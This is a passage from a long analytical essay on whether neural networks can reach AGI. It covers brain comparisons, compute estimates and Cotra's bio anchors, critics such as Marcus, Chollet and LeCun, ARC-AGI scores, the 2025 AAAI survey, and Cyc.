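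One explanation is that the best networks pick up visual features that work well on internet photographs but that primates don't use. In support of this, the 2023 study found that "harmonized" networks, which researchers train to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, predicted IT activity better than any others. So networks do partly resemble the brain, but making them more accurate no longer increases the resemblance. This counts against the idea that networks become more capable by becoming more like brains.

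The results for language look stronger at first. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings from people who were reading or listening. On some of the recordings, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted despite the noise, and models that were better at guessing the next word tended to fit the recordings better. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) adds a control by comparing models that learned to fill in missing words with similarly designed models that learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The weakest text model scored 0.23, while no protein model scored above 0.03. The score must therefore depend on what a model learned from text.

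Researchers disagree about what such scores show. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) argues against relying on them too heavily, and *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues that prediction scores are not enough. A high score can have trivial causes. Brain scans change slowly, so two scans taken seconds apart look alike. A model that encodes only the time of each scan can therefore score well if researchers test it on scans taken just before or after the ones they used to fit it. A model can also predict some brain activity from sentence length and position, without understanding the sentence.

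Even a clean score shows only that two systems carry some of the same information. Temperature records predict ice-cream sales fairly well, but this doesn't show that thermometers and customers work alike. If a brain and a language model both track the meaning of a sentence, their activity will be correlated even if they arrive at the meaning in different ways. *Computational Models to Study Language Processing in the Human Brain* (2024), a survey that defends the use of these models in neuroscience, reports the critics' point that the models differ from people in what they optimise, how they learn and how they are built. It replies that a wrong model can still be useful. That may be enough for neuroscience, but the argument for a route to AGI needs the mechanisms to be alike.

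### Learning rules, instincts and data

The brain probably doesn't learn by backpropagation, at least in its textbook form. The error signal would have to travel backwards through connections with the same strengths as the forward ones. A synapse carries its main signal in one direction, and biologists know of no mechanism that would keep the strengths of a separate backward path matched to those of the forward path. Each neuron would also have to preserve a record of its activity until the error signal arrived.

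Francis Crick argued in 1989 that the brain is unlikely to learn by backpropagation, but some of his objections are weaker now. In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn several tasks well when the backward connections have fixed random strengths, because the forward weights adapt to them. The brain may therefore achieve something similar to backpropagation by other means, though nobody has shown that it does.

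The brain also starts life with considerable structure. A foal can stand within an hour or two of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. But the genome can't specify every connection. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 6.2 billion bits, while the human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Storing even one bit per synapse would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome holds. Genes must therefore supply general rules for growth and learning, and experience determines much of what they leave unspecified.

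Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution's main contribution is a set of specialised cost functions, the brain's versions of a loss, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. If this is right, a network trained on one simple loss lacks something important. However, the difference would be in the training goals, and developers could in principle copy the brain's goals while still using neural networks.

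The brain also handles memory differently from artificial networks. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes gradually. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, the neocortex is the part that works more like an artificial network, and modern language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

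The largest measured difference is in data. Estimates of how many words a child hears range from a few million a year to over ten million, so 100 million by the early teens is a generous round figure. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, 10,000 times as many. For open models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio is over 100,000.

Children take in visual data as well as words. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the two eyes together send the brain two million bytes a second, that comes to about 10^14 bytes. Chinchilla's training text, at four bytes per token, comes to less than 6 × 10^12 bytes. By this count, the child has had more data than the model. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so vision can't explain most of the gap in words between children and models.

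A fairer comparison would use a network trained on only as much language as a child encounters. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on a realistic amount for a child still predict people's brain responses to language. These models have a reasonable grasp of grammar but nothing like a teenager's ability to reason. The gap strongly suggests that people have a more efficient way of learning, a better starting point, or both, though it does not prove that networks cannot learn from little data.

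### The computation in a human upbringing

The brain also offers a way to estimate how much computation general intelligence needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered four methods and consulted more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most counts the brain's signals. The low end of its range assumes 10^14 synapses, one signal per synapse every ten seconds, and one arithmetic operation per signal, which gives 10^13 operations a second. The high end assumes 10^15 synapses, one signal a second, and 100 operations per signal, which gives 10^17.

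Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%. The estimate doesn't assume that neurons perform arithmetic, and it is not a minimum, since there may be ways to do the same tasks with fewer operations.

That is the computation needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train. For a person, the nearest equivalent to training is growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so

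10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

The largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI system is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 500 times what a human brain performs during an upbringing, if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, the multiple falls from 50,000 to five. If the brain needed 10^21 operations a second, one upbringing would take 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times the estimate for the largest training run.

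On the central estimate, the computation used to train models passed that of a human upbringing years ago. Training Google's PaLM language model in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and PaLM was not AGI. The brain may learn more efficiently than any network, or the estimate may be too low. The calculation may also leave out the largest part of the computation, because a baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. We can't tell from the calculation which explanation is right, though they have very different implications for how much computation AGI will take.

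### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used calculations like this to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced her work, she warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux".

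Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She based several estimates on the brain, called them anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes them. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does during a human upbringing. Cotra adjusted it upwards to about 10^28 FLOP, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons, assuming that the average animal had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm.

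The other anchors assume a model that does as much computation per moment of experience as the brain. The genome anchor gives it as many weights as the human genome has bytes, while the three neural network anchors give it as many as a network of that power would normally have. These three differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped: up to about 17 minutes of experience for the short version, 12 days for the medium one and 32 years for the long one.

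Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, and spending on a training run to grow to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. She concluded that transformative AI had an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

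Several critics thought the method could not support those dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model depended on one or two inputs, mainly the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. He also noticed that the figure for algorithmic progress came largely from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values where it needed ranges.

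In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Her inputs implied that effective computation, which adjusts for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Later figures, which combine measurements with companies' plans, put the growth at 10.7-fold. Her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

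The table shows the effect with a simple extrapolation from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It gives the year in which effective computation would reach each anchor. The extrapolation leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and prices, so the dates in the fourth column are earlier than hers.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
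| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short | 15% | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long | 20% | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

(Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.)

With the higher growth rate, most of the probability falls around 2030. Tom Davidson later developed a model from Cotra's, and Alexander cites a more careful recalculation of it that also gives 2030 for AGI. Alexander counts this as a success for the method. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has displaced the scaling of neural networks.

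But we can learn little about the brain from this success. At 10.7-fold annual growth, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by less than three years. The forecast failed because its growth rate was wrong, and correcting the rate fixed it. Cotra could have chosen a number in the middle of the table for reasons unrelated to biology and reached almost the same date. We also don't know yet whether 2030 is right. If Brockman's claim about Astra is correct, even the corrected forecast was too late.

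### Brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the brain more weight than Cotra did and reaches a very different conclusion about today's models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex runs one fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet. The cortex's hundred million or so repeating units have much the same layered structure, whether they handle vision, movement or language. The method must be compact enough for the genome to specify. It also let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which evolution could not have prepared them for.

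In Byrnes's account, the brain has two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem supplies innate drives such as hunger and curiosity. In *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished*, he compares this arrangement to actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. In such a program, one part predicts what will happen, another chooses actions, and a third estimates how good the outcome will be. The program uses rewards to correct these estimates. He also thinks engineers could copy the method long before scientists understand the brain in detail, much as people can train an image classifier without knowing what each weight does.

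Byrnes does not expect language models to become superintelligent, whatever data or further training developers add. He does not defend this claim in *Foom & Doom 1*, but he gives part of his reasoning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Learning to imitate people's writing does not give a model their ability to keep learning for years. Lasting learning would have to come from extra code that keeps updating the weights, and he leaves open whether anyone could make this work.

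Byrnes guesses that his alternative could train a human-level AGI from scratch on one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Measured against PaLM, that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2.5 × 10^12 operations a second over a 32-year upbringing. This rate is below Carlsmith's entire range, which makes the guess optimistic, but it doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who was not estimating a minimum. Byrnes also guesses that getting from a first impressive result to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research.

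Readers pressed him on these points in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. One argued that the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a transformer, building a large predictive model of the world, and that language models lack the steering part, so AGI might be a language model with additions. Another pointed out that several designs perform about as well as the transformer, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Someone else replied that these designs might all share the same limit.

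Another objection is that if language models will never get there, there is little reason to expect an undiscovered method soon, given how long neuroscientists have looked for it. Byrnes himself gives a range of 5 to 25 years. A commenter supported the short end by noting that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost only about $200,000 in 2025, so many groups could afford experiments on that scale. He didn't think such reasons alone justified a probability above about 25% that the method would arrive within ten years. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues more broadly that needing new ideas doesn't mean AGI is far off, since the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback and long step-by-step reasoning all appeared between 2017 and 2024.

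Evidence since 2025 counts somewhat against Byrnes's view. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games suggest that it has something close to the ability to "figure things out" that he thinks language models lack. But each game is short, while his test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. No system is known to have done so.

A brain-like AGI would probably still be a neural network in the broad sense, because it would consist of simple units whose connections change with experience. So although Byrnes rejects the claim that language models will reach AGI, his view is compatible with some other neural network reaching it. If he is right about how much computation a brain-like AGI would need, a limit on very large training runs would not stop the system he fears.

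### What the analogy supports

The brain is strong evidence that AGI is possible. It is a physical network, grown from less than a gigabyte of genetic information and running on about 20 watts, that can learn to do everything people do. Anyone who thinks no trained network could be generally intelligent has to name something in living neurons that a computer can't reproduce. But the brain shows only what a network using its methods can do, not what a transformer trained to predict text can do.

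The analogy is weaker evidence about the route. It favours systems that learn over systems of hand-written rules, since most of what an adult knows can't have come from the genome. But it gives no reason to prefer today's designs to Byrnes's undiscovered method. The most literal use of the analogy would be whole brain emulation, a detailed computer model of one particular brain, which might involve no training. The brain also isn't evidence that methods unlike its own would fail, because evolution could only build on what earlier animals already had.

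The analogy with the brain is nearly useless for predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors both start from the human brain, but their estimates of the computation needed for training differ by a factor of ten trillion.

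## The case that neural networks will fall short

Human brains are networks too, but people can do things that artificial neural networks do badly. Critics have pointed to much the same abilities for decades: combining familiar ideas in new ways, coping with unfamiliar situations, learning throughout life, understanding the physical world and working reliably. They disagree about how much would have to change to fix these weaknesses, and several of the best-known critics expect the solution to be another neural network.

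### Which claim each critic denies

Sublime (2024) makes the most sweeping case in *The AI Race*, arguing that neural networks as such are a poor basis for AGI. Others would keep neural networks but combine them with something else. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, would add symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, and François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, would add an automatic search for short programs. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects mainly to language models. So does Richard Sutton, although his essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power work best in the long run. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI may still require a few breakthroughs.

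| Critic | A neural network can reach AGI | A language model can reach AGI | Enlarging present models is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublime | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Marcus | Denies, unless combined with symbolic AI | Denies | Denies |
| Chollet | Doubts, without program search | Doubts | Denies |
| LeCun | Accepts | Denies | Denies |
| Sutton | Accepts | Denies | Denies |
| Hassabis | Accepts | Leaves open | Doubts |

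Evidence against reaching artificial general intelligence by enlarging a single model is often presented as evidence against neural networks in general, but the two claims are very different. *Position* (2026) argues that a single enlarged model will run into shrinking returns and recommends systems of cooperating agents instead, but those agents would normally be neural networks too.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

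In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property of thought systematicity. A program that stores sentences as symbols and combines them by rules has this property because the same rule covers both sentences. A neural network might learn one sentence without the other, so even a network that handled both would not explain why people always can. They argued that a network that achieved systematicity by building symbols and rules out of its units would only be the hardware for a symbolic program.

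Their argument is about how to explain the human mind. It is weaker as a forecast about AI, because an engineer needs only one systematic network, not a guarantee that every network will be systematic. If that network builds its own symbols during training, neural networks are still the route to AGI.

A person who learns a new verb can immediately combine it with words they already know, such as "twice". In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether recurrent neural networks can do the same. They used about 20,000 simple commands, such as "jump twice and walk left", which a network had to translate into a series of actions. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the networks got over 99% of the rest right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, paired with its action, but still included longer commands with other verbs, such as "walk twice"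 and "run twice". The networks then got only about 1% of the longer "jump" commands right.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported a network that passed this test. It was a small, ordinary transformer, and the main change was in its training. Each exercise used a miniature language that gave invented words new meanings, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif" means a green circle, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. On new languages, the network did about as well as people, who got roughly 80% right, and it made similar mistakes. GPT-4 got 58%.

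The new network also got over 99% of the "jump" commands right. A neural network can therefore learn to be systematic, which answers the general form of the 1988 objection. But the network still failed when the answer had to be longer than any in its training, which leaves the narrower worry that networks are systematic only in the ways their training rewards.

### Situations unlike the training data

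Marcus has used a simple example since 1998. Suppose a network with four inputs and four outputs is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, a person who had seen the same examples would answer 1111, but the network typically outputs 1110.

The mistake follows from gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input is always 0 during training, so the weights attached to it never change. The last output learns to stay at 0 because 0 is always the correct output in training.

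A network that applies the same weights to every digit can avoid this problem, because what it learns from the first three digits also works for the last. Training on some odd numbers would help too. But both remedies require someone to anticipate the gap, and Marcus worries that no developer can anticipate every gap in the real world.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players at StarCraft II, a video game about building and commanding armies. Sublime notes that the program could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew, while even weak human players can handle a new map.

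Even strong Go programs have weaknesses that an amateur can exploit. In 2022, researchers trained a program to find positions that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, played badly. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by creating positions in which KataGo failed to protect large ring-shaped groups of stones from capture. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the method and beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games. Developers trained KataGo on such positions, but attackers found new ones that worked.

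Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites these defeats in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He blames "large feedforward circuits", in which information passes once from input to output. Deciding whether a long chain of stones is connected can take many steps. A circuit with a fixed number of layers has to approximate the idea of a connected chain with a huge collection of special cases, some of which will be missing.

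Russell's explanation fits a single pass through a network well, but it fits language models less well now that they reason at length. Each token they write becomes input for another pass, so the number of steps can grow with the difficulty of the problem, though this doesn't make the models robust.

### Learning that lasts

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Developers could keep training the model while it is in use, but the new training tends to overwrite weights that older skills depend on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

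Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. The researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few little-used units to random weights. Their result counts against the standard training method, but the modified system is still a neural network trained by backpropagation.

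Sutton also objects more broadly that language models learn to imitate what people wrote instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He wants systems that learn from experience for as long as they run, without a separate training phase. Reinforcement learning already gives models some experience of this kind, but that training stops before the models are released.

Developers mostly work around the problem. They have models keep notes and search records of earlier work, and they give the models new weights every few months. Notes are good for storing facts and plans, but they are probably a poorer substitute for practice, since a person does not learn to play tennis by reading notes on it.

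### A model of the physical world

LeCun made his case again at Davos in January 2026, saying that language models succeed because "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Software can pass the bar exam, yet there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He thinks that an agent needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and that training on text alone can't produce a good enough one.

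A 2024 experiment supports his concern. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid routes almost every time without learning a reliable map. The street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

By contrast, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can learn a world model from sequences of symbols. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. However, good performance doesn't prove that a network has learned a world model.

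LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs to build world models from video. He calls his design a joint embedding predictive architecture. One part turns a scene into a compact description, and another predicts the description of what happens next rather than every pixel. The system is meant to predict a car's path, for example, while ignoring the movement of each leaf in the background.

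This design is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it among the targeted innovations that the more moderate sceptics favour. If LeCun is right, neural networks remain the main route to AGI, but the industry is training the wrong kind.

His examples from daily life are also less decisive than they seem. Driverless taxis that rely on neural networks already carry passengers in several cities, though only in approved areas. The lack of household robots may come from a shortage of training data about movement, since no one has recordings of hands doing housework on the scale of the internet. The leading models now train on images as well as text.

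### Mistakes that accumulate

In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, points out that some models solve mathematics problems at gold-medal level but fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. IBM has an interest here because it is developing the combined methods she recommends, but such unevenness is easy to find. Sublime describes how GPT-3.5, when asked where a series of conferences had taken place, listed only the odd years and wrongly stated that there had been no conference in the even ones.

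LeCun has argued that such errors must accumulate. If each step has an independent chance e of going wrong, and one error ruins the result, the chance of getting n steps right is

(1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of 1%, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At 1,000 steps, success is almost impossible.

But an error doesn't have to ruin the result, because a model can check its work. If it catches and repairs nine of every ten errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a task of 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time. Longer tasks still fail more often, as they do in OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents. The formula gives no reason to think the error rate will stop falling at a particular level, though.

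Some errors come from the way developers test models. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argued that models state guesses as fact partly because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a wrong guess scores no worse. Developers can change the scoring without redesigning the network.

### Sublime's case against neural networks as such

These objections mostly concern particular designs or kinds of training. Sublime argues that the limits come from features all current neural networks share. His examples date from 2023 and earlier, but if his argument about the basic method is sound, it should still apply to newer networks.

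He begins with the format of inputs and outputs, which is fixed before training, and claims that changing it means training again from scratch. He concludes that it is "absolutely impossible" for such a system to connect to things it was not meant to, as AI does in films.

The premise was already too strong when he wrote. In 2022, DeepMind built Flamingo by attaching a trained image network to Chinchilla, a finished language model, leaving Chinchilla's weights unchanged and training only new connecting parts. The conclusion doesn't follow either. Text is a fixed format, but it can include computer commands, so a model that writes text can operate any program that other software lets it reach.

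His next objection concerns the loss. Gradient descent needs a loss whose slope it can calculate, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. There is no obvious formula for how good a chess move or a piece of advice is. Reinforcement learning gets around much of this. In its simplest form, it changes the weights in proportion to

score × ∇ log p(choice),

where p(choice) is the probability that the network gave to the choice it made, and ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the weights. Only the network's own probability needs a slope. The score can be a bare 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which is roughly how AlphaGo Zero, one of Sublime's own examples, learned from games. He is right that someone must still supply a score, and for tasks that call for judgement this remains hard.

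He also says that gradient-based learning can't accommodate hard rules or symbolic structure. An engineer can't teach a network a rule by inserting it as a weight, but networks can write programs and pass them to software that follows rules exactly. Whether this combination still counts as a neural network depends partly on how the term is defined.

In the most ambitious part of the paper, Sublime argues mathematically that self-training can't lead to an explosion of intelligence. He defines a quantity L, which is positive if a network can handle more cases than its training examples covered, zero if it can handle only those, and negative if it can't handle even those. L depends partly on S, the number of examples relative to the network's complexity. He assumes that L never falls as S increases and that L approaches zero as S grows without limit.

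These assumptions contradict the rest of his account. If L never falls and ends at zero, it can never have been positive, which would mean that no network could ever handle a case outside its training. He presumably means that L rises at first and falls later.

Even with that correction, the conclusion doesn't follow. If the examples cover every case, the network has no further cases to handle, so L is zero even though the network is perfect. Sublime anticipates this objection by arguing that the range of problems for AGI is probably infinite. Examples could then never cover every case, but his formula still doesn't show how far a network gets before it stops improving. For example, no human could beat AlphaGo Zero by the time its progress slowed.

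The part of the case that holds up is a reasonable list of weaknesses, above all the amount of data that networks need. Sublime also sets a high standard by defining AGI as an agent that could do any intellectual task a person can, faster and better. A system could fall well short of that and still meet OpenAI's definition.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) goes further, concluding that neural networks can't achieve genuine understanding. It draws partly on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Searle meant it to apply to every computer program, including symbolic ones, so it gives no reason to prefer another kind of program to neural networks. AGI is also usually defined by what a system can do, and the man in the room would pass a test of that without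 understanding Chinese.

### ARC-AGI as a test of the objections

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system could learn something new. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. It must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. In one puzzle, the grid is black with green lines, and the solver has to fill every closed loop with yellow.

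The puzzles assume only basic ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule and kept some puzzles secret, so that a system couldn't succeed by recalling a similar problem. He wanted to separate a system's ability to learn from the amount of practice a developer could give it.

| Version | Format | Early result | Best later result |
|---|---|---|---|
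| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | Low single digits (2025) | About 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

For five years, the results supported Chollet. In 2020, a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations scored 20%. GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, even though developers had greatly scaled up pretraining since GPT-3. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. The higher score cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98% for 52 cents per puzzle.

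ARC Prize designed the second version to resist trial and error. Its puzzles often combine several rules, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer from the examples. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The third version replaces the grids with small games in which players must discover the controls and the goal. Players score higher the fewer actions they need. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July 2026, up from a best score of 0.5% less than five months earlier.

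Astra's two scores on the third version come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and the game. The lower score came from the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies. The higher score came from a harness using features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves. Both runs used the same weights, so the 37-point difference came from memory, not from a larger or better-trained model.

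Critics can fairly say that a general learner should not need special help to remember its earlier reasoning. But the result also suggests that much of the apparently poor reasoning came from poor record-keeping, which is easier to fix. It supports the view in *Position* that the system around a model matters as well as its size.

The scores show that systems built on language models can solve unfamiliar puzzles. They also suggest that enlarging pretrained models was not enough, because the big jump on the first version came with training to reason. By 2025, Chollet had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

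His concern about practice is harder to settle. Developers can train on public puzzles and generate many more like them. ARC Prize found in 2025 that a Google model referred to the puzzles' standard colour codes in its reasoning, although they were not in the prompt. This suggests that the model already knew the type of puzzle, even though the secret puzzles themselves were new to it. A new version of the test is therefore most informative in its first weeks, and AI scores on each version so far have started near zero. If a future version is easy for people and the leading models do well on it at once, the objection that neural networks cannot handle unfamiliar situations will be very weak, at least for problems with definite answers.

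### What the AAAI survey asked

Critics often cite the 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence that most researchers agree with them, but the results are often misquoted. Of the three separate findings, only one has both a clear question and a figure for the whole topic of AGI.

The finding is that 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, and Fortune (2025) both keep close to this wording, while Live Science refers instead to scaling up large language models. Fortune adds that the result appears to support LeCun's view of language models, which are a narrower subject than the one in the question.

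Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* says instead that the association asked whether neural networks "alone" would be enough, and that the vast majority said no. The association may have asked such a question, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports, separately from the figure on scaling, that 84% thought it insufficient to rely "solely" on neural networks. But it doesn't give the question's wording. If respondents saw the word "alone" or "solely", the 84% would be evidence against the broadest claim about neural networks, while the 76% is evidence only against the narrowest.

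Respondents also estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered put it at 50% or more. Only slightly over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning (AAAI, 2025), so this was the view of about 161 of 261 people, or roughly a third of the full sample of 475. The Decoder reports it as the view of over 60% of researchers. People who study reasoning were probably more likely to answer these questions. It is also unclear what "50% symbolic" means for a language model that writes a program and runs it.

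The survey has other limits. About 20% of respondents were students, and 53% came from North America. They answered before GPT-5 was released and before any ARC-AGI-3 scores were published.

Experts also have a poor record of judging methods. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces a survey from 2012 and 2013, when neural networks were becoming the main method for image recognition. Researchers asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. Only 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, fewer than the 47.9% who chose cognitive science, and 32.5% chose methods that were then completely unknown.

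Later sceptics did no better. AI100 (2021), a long-running study based at Stanford, suggested that deep learning's dominance might be coming to an end. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), published months before ChatGPT appeared, gave five reasons why deep networks were not ready to be the technique of choice for AGI. Neither was refuted outright, since dominating the field is not the same as achieving AGI, but anyone who had moved funding away from neural networks because of them would have missed the fastest progress in the field's history.

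### Hassabis, LeCun and the missing breakthroughs

Hassabis's view is notable because he runs a company that would benefit if present methods were enough. At Davos he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade, though not with models built exactly like today's. Kahn reports that he thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed. The areas he listed were learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning.

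Kahn groups him with LeCun as someone who thinks language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, but his own remarks don't go that far. In December 2025 he had said that scaling would at the least be a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He also defines AGI demandingly, as having every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. By his standard, AGI would have to come up with important conjectures as well as prove existing ones. OpenAI's models have solved open problems since then, but the solutions don't meet that requirement because people had already posed the problems.

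In September 2026, LeCun was still rejecting language models as a route to human-level intelligence, and Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. Sutton disagrees with Marcus about the remedy. He told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The critics agree that language models lack something but disagree about what it is, so their agreement doesn't give any single rival approach much support.

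Even if AGI requires a breakthrough, we can't conclude much about when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an especially strong form of scepticism, in which current systems can neither become AGI nor invent the designs that would. Someone who accepts only that current systems can't become AGI might still expect it soon, because language models already do part of the research at the companies that build them. The design these models help find may or may not be a neural network.

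## Other routes to general intelligence

Several other methods have had serious backing as routes to general intelligence. Their prospects depend on how well they perform against the leading neural networks on the same task. Some of the most successful contain a neural network.

### Cyc and hand-written knowledge

In symbolic AI, people write facts and rules in a formal language, and a program called an inference engine works out what follows. The largest attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. Scientific American gives examples of its rules: every daughter is someone's child, parents love their children, and people smile when they see a person they love. If a user adds that Mia is Ana's daughter, the engine concludes that Mia is Ana's child, then that Ana loves Mia, then that seeing Mia makes Ana smile. It can also work backwards from a question to the rules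 that would settle it, and a person can inspect every step in either direction.

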